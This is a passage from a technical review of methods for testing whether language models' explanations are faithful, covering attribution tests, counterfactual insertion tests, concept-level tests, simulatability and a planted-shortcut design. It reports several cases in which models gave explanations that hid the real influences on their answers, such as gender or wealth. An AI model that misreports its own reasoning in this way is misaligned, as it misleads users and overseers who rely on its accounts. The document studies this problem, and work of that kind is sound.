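Another option is to leave the model unchanged and replace the removed words with natural ones. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) does this to compute attributions for models that generate text. It replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's suggestions and measures how far the probability of the model's original next token falls. If it falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose some. This repeats until the original next token stays among the model's top three even when the 70% of tokens that rank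 lowest are replaced. On six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, Zhao and Shan found ReAGent more faithful than seven other methods. Their test blanked out random parts of each token's internal representation instead of replacing words, so ReAGent's better result did not come merely from altering the input in the same way as the test.

Natural replacements can restore what the tester meant to remove. If the tester removes "gorgeous" from "a gorgeous, witty and moving drama", a good language model will probably suggest another compliment. The tested model's confidence will then hardly change, so "gorgeous" will seem unimportant. Random words avoid this problem, but they make the text strange again.

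### ICE

Basu and Chakraborty keep both the model and the imperfect alterations, but compare every explanation with random ones under two different alterations. They keep the top 20% of tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after excluding tokens that give away the label. They calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retained share = (score after the alteration − score on an empty input) / (score on the full text − score on an empty input)

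In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty review 0.50, a difference of 0.28. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives 0.72, which keeps 0.22 of that difference, or 79%. Replacing them instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and keeps 39%.

They then do the same with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the explanation. The explanation's win rate against these sets is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement. They call an average win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random, and below 50% anti-faithful. Since every random set removes as much text as the explanation does, the general damage from missing words should largely cancel out. It may not cancel completely, because removing adjectives damages a text differently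 from removing function words.

The main experiments covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets with 500 texts from each, and attributions from attention and gradients. These are the average win rates for attention, in percent, with deletion first and replacement second:

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
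| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
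| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In five of the 28 cases (18%), changing the alteration moved the win rate across the 55% line that separates positive evidence from its absence. Nine cases changed category when all four labels are counted. The most extreme change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention went from clearly faithful to worse than random. The median difference was about 3 points. Basu and Chakraborty's 95% intervals for individual win rates extend roughly 2 to 5 points either side, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

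Neither deletion nor replacement is consistently the stricter test. On long reviews, attention usually had a higher win rate with replacement than with deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very odd fragment.

A third alteration replaced each word with a placeholder token, whose meaning GPT-2 had never learned. In a side experiment with 100 short reviews, GPT-2's win rate for attention was only about 13% with placeholders, compared with 59.8% with deletion. Anyone who had tried only placeholders would have concluded that attention was badly misleading.

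With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method scored below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. For Llama 3.1, the gradient method sometimes chose "a" over words like "gorgeous", and in those cases every random set did better. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such explanations actively mislead users. That is fair for the worst cases, but a method as good as chance would score below 50% about half the time, and only nine of the 18 scored below 45%.

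Other choices also affected the result. GPT-2's win rate for attention on short reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% depending on the prompt's wording. On German texts, keeping half of the tokens instead of a tenth raised the rate from 47.2% to 66.6%. GPT-2 was also right on only 31–34% of the sentence pairs, about what guessing among three labels would give, so the explanations there are of answers that were essentially guesses.

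Basu and Chakraborty repeated the comparison in six other languages, where win rates for attention ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. Some of that range comes from differences between the datasets. For GPT-2 on French, attention's win rate was 15.8% with native reviews and 37.6% with reviews translated from English.

The test may be unable to judge a single explanation even when the average result is good. In a further experiment with BERT, Basu and Chakraborty checked whether each explanation beat its random alternatives by a statistically significant margin. In 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, none did. Significance is especially hard to reach on short texts. A ten-token sentence has only 45 possible pairs of tokens, so the best pair will turn up about twice in 100 random draws.

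Basu and Chakraborty say that no earlier framework offered random comparisons of matching size. ERASER did include random rankings, but only as averages over a dataset and without a significance test. Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with win rates against random selections on 120 tests in which they removed steps from a model's written reasoning. The verdicts on comprehensiveness differed in 44% of cases, nearly always because comprehensiveness was high and the win rate was not. The 44% depends on counting comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass, a threshold DeYoung and colleagues never proposed. Even so, one explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of the random selections, which shows that a high raw score can mean little.

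ICE recommends using at least two alterations and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so both alterations could be wrong in the same direction. ICE's main experiments keep only the highlighted words and never remove them, so they test whether those words were enough for the answer but not whether the model needed them.

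### Averaging over likely replacements

A tester who replaces a word has to choose what to put there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing by trying every token in the model's vocabulary and weighting each by how likely the model considers it in that position. For a prompt p and a response r, the attribution of the token in position i is

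Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

A positive value means that the token made the response more likely than a typical replacement would have. A negative value means that it made the response less likely. The denominator is an average over every possible token w:

P(r | p with token i unknown) = Σ_w P(r | p with w in position i) · P(w | the rest of the prompt)

The difficulty is the last factor. A language model gives the probability of a token from the text before it, but here the text after it matters too. Bayes' rule, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability, solves this:

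P(w | the rest) = P(w | before) · P(after | before, w) / Σ_v P(v | before) · P(after | before, v)

The denominator sums over every token v in the vocabulary, so the weights add up to 1. The model can compute everything on the right-hand side, because this only requires predicting text from what came earlier.

As an invented example, suppose a model reads a review ending in "not bad" and answers "positive", and only three words could plausibly come before "bad":

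| Word | Probability of the word | Probability of "bad" after it | Weight | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "so" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "really" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The products of the first two columns are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted average probability of "positive" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. The attribution of "not" is log(0.8/0.38), or about 0.74. If deleting "not" lowered the probability to 0.1, the same log ratio would be 2.08.

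The attribution is smaller partly because the average includes "not" itself. Including the original token limits every score. The denominator is at least that token's weight times P(r | p), so Aᵢ can't exceed −log of the weight (0.92 here). If the surrounding text makes a token 99% predictable, its attribution can't exceed 0.01, however badly the model would do without it. A low score may therefore mean only that the model could have guessed the token.

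Shilpika and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the context made predictable. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the formula's ceiling prevents highly predictable tokens from having high positive scores. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more exceptions, which the researchers take as a sign of poorly converged training, but these older, weaker models might differ from newer ones for many other reasons.

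The study tested seven prompts, including "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?", on eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers analyzed one response per model for each prompt and way of generating text. The best result came from a Llama model that gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe, in a prompt that began with "Passage". The second half of that word, "age", had a negative score, and the model gave a high weight to "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the answer coherent, as the attribution had led the researchers to predict.

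One such case shows that the method can be useful, but not how often. Shilpika and colleagues also compared it with five other methods on six of the models, using comprehensiveness, the sufficiency gap and two related measures, and found it better or close in most cases. But seven prompts are too few to rank methods. On a single model, a simple sign test would be significant only if one method beat another on all seven prompts (p = 0.016), because six out of seven gives p = 0.125. The researchers chose and edited the prompts themselves, and running the same seven on more models doesn't make them more representative. Their tests also replaced tokens, which may favor a method based on replacement.

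The method takes a lot of compute because it needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 30-token prompt takes 1.5 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements, which would take far fewer runs but would require a cut-off in a method they describe as free of parameters.

They also claim that because the score follows from statistical first principles, it evaluates the correctness of its own results. Bayes' rule does guarantee that the score equals the log ratio defined by the formula, provided the model's probabilities are read accurately and the sum is complete, but it doesn't show that this ratio is the right measure of importance. Because the method changes one token at a time, if a prompt contains the same clue twice, both copies could score near zero. The score also measures the probability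 of one exact response, so a token could score highly for affecting the response's wording even if it doesn't affect the meaning.

The weights may also be a weak point, because developers often train chat models to predict replies and not the user's messages. The probabilities these models give to prompt tokens may therefore be a poor guide to natural replacements. Shilpika and colleagues say that the method concerns only the distribution of text and makes no claim about the model's decision process. Testing whether its high-scoring tokens are the true reasons for an answer would require cases in which those reasons are already known.

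## Experiments on explanations that language models write

A written explanation doesn't highlight words for researchers to delete, so most experiments start with a change to the input. Researchers see how the change affects the model's answer, then check whether the explanation accounts for the result.

### The counterfactual test

The original version, which Parcalabescu and Frank criticize, is the insertion test from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). An explanation fails if it mentions none of the inserted words even though they changed the answer.

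One example comes from e-SNLI, where the model has to say whether a first sentence makes a second one true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

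They trained several versions of T5, an older language model, to give answers and explain them. They then searched for insertions like "blue", trying random adjectives and adverbs as well as insertions generated by a second trained model. For the version that did worst on each dataset, they found a successful insertion for 37% of the examples in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE (which of two sentences violates common sense) and 59% in CoS-E (multiple-choice common-sense questions). An example counts if any attempted insertion succeeds, so a longer search would produce higher percentages, and they are not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful.

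They also tried a test that resembles the sufficiency gap, in which they rebuilt an input from the explanation and checked whether the model gave the same answer. In one case, the model justified "neutral" by writing "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", which contradicts the explanation. In e-SNLI, 8–10% of the explanations failed this test, compared with 23–40% in ComVE. The e-SNLI figure is probably too low, because the researchers could rebuild an input for fewer than half of the examples.

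### Correlating mentions with changes in probability

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out two faults in the insertion test. A model could pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that would always include the inserted word. Also, an insertion counts as influential only if it changes the top answer, so raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count, while raising it from 1% to 49% does not.

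Their replacement is the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT. For each of many insertions, they measure the total variation distance between the model's output distributions before and after, and record whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two:

CCT = (D₁ − D₀) / s × √(m(1 − m))

Here D₁ is the average distance for insertions that the explanation mentions, D₀ is the average for the others, s is the standard deviation of all the distances, and m is the share of insertions that the explanations mention.

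In one example, the text was about people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of 0.70. The model's explanation mentioned this influential word, saying that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. In another example, inserting "corrupt" before "father and son" gave a distance of only 0.07, and the explanation left the word out. Both cases raise the correlation. A model that repeats the whole input as its explanation gets no credit, because there are no unmentioned words to compare with the mentioned ones.

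A perfect score is almost impossible because a mention is either present or absent, while distances vary continuously. The scores are therefore more useful for comparisons than as absolute grades.

Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models, each prompted with 20 solved examples that included human-written explanations. These are the results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining:

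| Dataset | Unfaithful by the original test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA, another set of common-sense questions, were the most faithful of the three by the original test but the least faithful by CCT. The human explanations in ECQA are long and refute every wrong option. The model's imitations repeated much of the question, so they usually mentioned the inserted word whether or not it had mattered. The low CCT score may therefore reflect the style of the examples in the prompt as much as any limit on what the model could have reported.

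Siegel and colleagues also answer Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency. They argue that if changing an input shifts the output distribution, then the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context. They add that looking inside a model isn't automatically more reliable. One method tried to use a model's internal activity to detect answers that contradicted information encoded in the model, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features. Their reply is a good defense of CCT as a test of what the answer depends on, but it doesn't address whether the model produces its answer and its explanation by separate processes.

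### How much the probabilities add

A larger study suggests that the probabilities matter less than the title of the 2024 paper implies. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on 20,000 insertions per dataset. They introduced a simpler score, phi-CCT, which replaces the total variation distance with a binary measure of whether the model's top answer changed. It needs no token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that don't return them.

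Across the combinations of dataset, model and prompt, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, and the original test accounted for 9%. Most of CCT's advantage therefore came from penalizing explanations that mention words indiscriminately. Using the model's probabilities added little, probably because most random insertions barely changed them, and the insertions that changed them a lot usually changed the answer too.

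The two scores were bound to agree somewhat because they use the same explanations and the same mentions. The 92% also describes scores computed over many insertions. A tester would miss more by ignoring the probabilities when checking a single explanation or looking for a weak but steady influence, like the effect of gender that Yang and colleagues found in the log-odds but hardly at all in the answers.

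*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about pictures, using about 5,300 pairs of images made by removing one object from each picture with an image editor. Scores on a yes/no version of the test were often close to the maximum. CCT showed a clearer difference, with higher scores for explanations written after the answer than for reasoning written before it. The yes/no version counts every unchanged answer as a pass, so its scores are bound to be high when answers rarely change. Phi-CCT doesn't have this fault, so the result is better evidence for using a correlation than for using probabilities.

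Answering before explaining does not always improve CCT. When Llama 2 70B answered first, its CCT was higher on e-SNLI (0.411 versus 0.304) but lower on ComVE (0.172 versus 0.238) than when it explained first.

### Wordiness and model size

Both correlation scores depend heavily on how often insertions change the answer. Let t be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of the other insertions that they mention, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

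phi-CCT = √k (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)]

On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation:

| Style | t | f | phi-CCT if half the insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Short | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Long explanations score better than short ones only when influential insertions are common. Random insertions rarely change the answer, so short explanations tend to score better. As expected from the formula, Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked it to be concise.

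They therefore propose a third measure, F-AUROC, which treats the explanation as a detector of influential words. They ask for explanations at several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plot t against f for each length, and measure the area under the outline of the points. The result doesn't depend on k. If both rows in the table came from one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the mentions carry no information. The measure cannot fall below 0.5, so a model that systematically mentions the wrong words scores the same as one that mentions words at random.

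By all of these measures, more accurate models were more faithful, and larger models were generally more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. Siegel and colleagues are cautious about the reason. On common-sense questions, an accurate model probably answers for much the same reasons that a person would give. It could therefore score well by writing the explanation a person would give, even without access to its own reasons. The trend might not hold when people would disapprove of the model's true reason.

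Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) also trained models on this kind of test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They rewarded models for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed the answer, which raised phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664.

A failed test can be hard to interpret when the inserted word should not have mattered. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether an older man was outdoors, given that he was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. With the building described as "greyish", it gave "entailment" 93.8%, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful, and a reader would not guess from it that the color of the building had changed the answer.

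Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of written explanations should treat sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation. Any adjective in that position might have had the same effect as "greyish". If so, the explanation still omits something important, but it omits the answer's instability rather than the color's influence. Trying several harmless adjectives would help to distinguish these two cases. The study of edited images includes a control of this kind, in which pictures go through the editor without losing an object. Removing the object shifted the answers more than editing alone did.

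### Changing concepts instead of words

People are more likely to ask whether an applicant's gender or a patient's symptoms affected an answer than whether a random adverb did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations at the level of concepts like these.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

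To do this systematically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is missing or different. They collect 50 answers to each version, along with the reasoning that precedes each answer. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions:

effect = Σ p′(y) · log[p′(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, where p is the distribution for the original question and p′ the one for the edited question. For the nursing example, the sum is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, and the total variation distance is 0.44. The two measures can differ much more when an edit produces an answer that the model almost never gave before, because the ratio inside the logarithm is then very large. Siegel and colleagues preferred the total variation distance partly for this reason.

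Matton and colleagues then measure how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. They define a question's causal concept faithfulness as the correlation, across its concepts, between these citation rates and the concepts' effects. Since 50 answers give noisy estimates and most questions contain only a few concepts, they use a statistical model that pools information across questions. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

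They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model came first on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The results for individual questions are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, one asking for help with measurements and the other checking the oven. The models had to say which man was "generally incompetent", or that the answer was undetermined.

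| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the concept that had little effect and never mentioned the one with the largest effect. Its score for the question was −0.34. The plain correlation of the figures in the table is −0.50, and the published score is probably less negative because the pooling pulls each question towards the average. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a considerable effect. A model can therefore get a good overall score even when its explanations leave out something a user would want to know about. Matton and colleagues recommend looking at the pattern across concepts as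 well as the score.

With the original wording, both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training that makes models decline such questions when they mention social groups. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the refusals depended on the mention of wealth. GPT-3.5 was also more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, and its explanations didn't mention this bias either.

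In one medical question, a 19-year-old cheerleader with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed at practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

GPT-4o wrote the edited questions and judged what each explanation cited, and it sometimes made mistakes. MIT CSAIL was involved in the study, and its article *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* notes that the method can also underestimate the effects of highly correlated concepts. An explanation that cites one of two redundant concepts, such as a patient's weight and her refusal to eat, would then look less faithful than it is.

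### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't check what an explanation mentions. It measures simulatability directly. An observer, also a language model, sees the original question and answer along with a similar new question, and predicts the model's new answer once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

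If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as observers. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The second question in each pair described another case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age. These cases are more natural than sentences with random adverbs, and changing two features can reveal interactions that single changes miss.

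Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher gains, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models, unlike in Siegel and colleagues' study.

In about 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it swerved into the men.

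The researchers tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, which therefore provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

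The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but a more modest interpretation is also possible. A model trained to treat chest pain as a strong sign of heart disease might rely on it when answering and mention it when explaining, without observing its own reasoning. Its explanation would still predict its behavior better than one from a model that had learned slightly different associations.

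The measure uses the models' answers rather than their probabilities, which limits the possible score. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes answers differently when asked again. The model's actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Comparing the observer's forecast with the probability of each answer would remove this noise for models whose probabilities are available.

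### Describing the answer distribution

A language model could in principle report its probabilities in words. If asked for the main city of France, it might write that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are possible. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure, SelfReflect, to check whether such a summary matches the answers the model actually gives.

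The SelfReflect score measures how closely a summary of a model's answers to a question matches the answers themselves. Fifty answers are sampled from the model, then one more, in which a word is hidden. A second language model, the judge, guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the judge should assign the same probabilities to the possible words both times. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better.

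In tests on summaries of known quality, SelfReflect scored a good summary above one with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and above one that was accurate but left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time. A language model asked to rate the summaries detected those omissions only 47.9% of the time. SelfReflect also agreed with the majority of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.690 against 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement).

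The models themselves did poorly. The table gives average scores in thousandths on three sets of factual questions:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When asked to summarize everything they might say, these models described their answers less well than an ordinary answer did, even though an ordinary answer mentions only one possibility. Models trained specifically to reason had the same difficulty. For 36% of questions, Qwen 2.5 72B's reasoned summary gave several possibilities even though its sampled answers all agreed. The models did much better after reading 20 of their own answers, and matched people given the same task.

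The models could describe a distribution they were given but couldn't reliably report their own. A tester without access to token probabilities should therefore sample answers instead of asking the model how likely each one is. The study predates the strongest current models, which may do better.

### What each test takes as the truth

All of these tests compare the explanation with the model's behavior, but they use different parts of that behavior as the standard:

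| Test | What counts as the truth | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Whether an inserted word changed the answer | Answers |
| CCT | How far an inserted word moved the output distribution | Token probabilities |
| phi-CCT and F-AUROC | Whether an inserted word changed the answer | Answers |
| Causal concept faithfulness | How far changing a concept moved the distribution of answers | 50 sampled answers per question |
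| Simulatability gain | The model's answers to similar real cases | One answer per case |
| SelfReflect | The range of answers the model gives to one question | Many sampled answers |

Only CCT requires token probabilities, and phi-CCT gives similar results without them. Some tests still use the output distribution but estimate it by sampling. SelfReflect is the only test in which the model is prompted to describe the distribution itself, so a summary could get an excellent score without giving any reason for the answer.

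The different standards may partly explain why the studies disagree about model size. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to mention influential adjectives and adverbs in common-sense questions, where it is usually acceptable to state the natural reason. Matton and colleagues included questions on which a model might have learned not to mention what influenced its answer, and the more advanced models did no better on those questions.

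Each standard also allows a different way to score well without explaining much. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model trained on their tests might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting 50 sampled answers together would probably get a very good SelfReflect score. For simulatability gain, a list of the model's answers to every similar case would allow perfect predictions. Someone who equates faithfulness with predicting behavior would have to call that list perfectly faithful. Someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer would learn very little from it, and would need tests on models whose true reasons the researchers already know.

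## Experiments in which the true reason is known

When an explanation does badly on a faithfulness test, either the explanation or the test could be at fault. It is hard to tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the true reason for the output. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up a case where they know the true reason. They then test a correct and an incorrect explanation of the same output and see which does better.

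The share of such pairs in which the right explanation comes out ahead is the test's diagnosticity, a measure from Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*:

D = P(the test rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Tossing a coin would give 0.5. A high figure means little, though, unless the researchers really know which explanation in each pair is right.

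### Established methods against random numbers

Chan and colleagues started from a disagreement between tests of explanations. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", the sufficiency gap ranked occlusion's attribution first of four and LIME's last, while a test that counts how many words must be removed before the label changes ranked LIME's first and occlusion's last.

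They did not know the true reasons, so they used a substitute. The "faithful" explanation in each pair came from LIME, occlusion or a gradient method, and the "unfaithful" one gave every word a random number. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network. These are the average diagnosticities, in percent, and the average number of model runs per explanation:

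| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Sufficiency gap | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the probability as words return | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |

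Comprehensiveness did best, with the sufficiency gap close behind, and both took little compute. The tests that use probabilities generally did better than the two that use only labels.

The 8.1% figure is low largely because Chan and colleagues gave no credit for ties. Most pairs tied, since deleting one word rarely changes the label. With half credit for ties, the figure could be as high as 54% (8.1 plus half of the remaining 91.9). The test usually gives the two explanations the same score rather than ranking the wrong one higher.

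The comparison assumes that an established method is more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is false for a share ε of the pairs, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They did not measure ε, and argue only that established methods use information from the model and random numbers don't. Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons with random selections can't be used to estimate ε, because they relied on a probability test, which would make the argument circular. The pairs also introduce some circularity, because about a third of the "faithful" explanations came from occlusion and LIME, which delete words, and such methods have an advantage on tests that delete words.

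Even with every pair labeled correctly, distinguishing an attribution from random numbers is much easier than determining whether it is correct. A test that never runs the model and just counts the adjectives among the top-ranked words could have a respectable diagnosticity, because attributions for film reviews tend to put words like "gorgeous" near the top, while random numbers do so only by luck. But the test would also reward an attribution for ranking "gorgeous" highly when the model had relied on something else.

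Chan and colleagues suggest that future studies use a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose reasons researchers can read from its weights. Researchers could then check explanations against the model's true reasons. This would be an easy test, however, because a linear model has no interactions like the one in "not bad".

### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to train an ordinary neural network on data with an artificial shortcut. Suppose researchers insert the nonsense word "zorb" into some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive, whatever the reviewer thought. If the network learns the shortcut, they know why it calls a hostile review containing "zorb" positive. The probabilities below are invented:

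| Review | Full text | Without "zorb" | Without the opinion word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zorb a dull film" | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| "zorb a gorgeous film" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For the hostile review, highlighting "zorb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.92 and highlighting "dull" has −0.01, so the test correctly favors "zorb" by a wide margin. The favorable review is a poor test case because either cue is enough by itself, so deleting one hardly matters, and it is unclear whether "zorb" is the only true reason. We can therefore be most confident that we know the true reason when the shortcut and the ordinary evidence support opposite predictions.

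Researchers control the data but not what the network learns from it, so they should at least check that adding "zorb" to new hostile reviews changes the answer. A model may also use features that the researchers meant to be irrelevant, as it could have in Hooker and colleagues' 16-feature dataset. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) found a related problem. Reweighting the training data largely removed misleading associations between words and labels, yet models trained on that data still showed much of the original bias, apparently because the reweighting adversely affected more complex combinations of words.

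A planted word is also an unusually easy reason to find, because it acts alone and deleting it is enough to reveal its effect. A real classifier might instead rely on redundant words, where deleting any one changes little, or on a review's length or general style, which no short list of words can capture. Doing well on "zorb" is therefore evidence that a test can detect conspicuous single-word causes, but only weak evidence that it can detect these other kinds.

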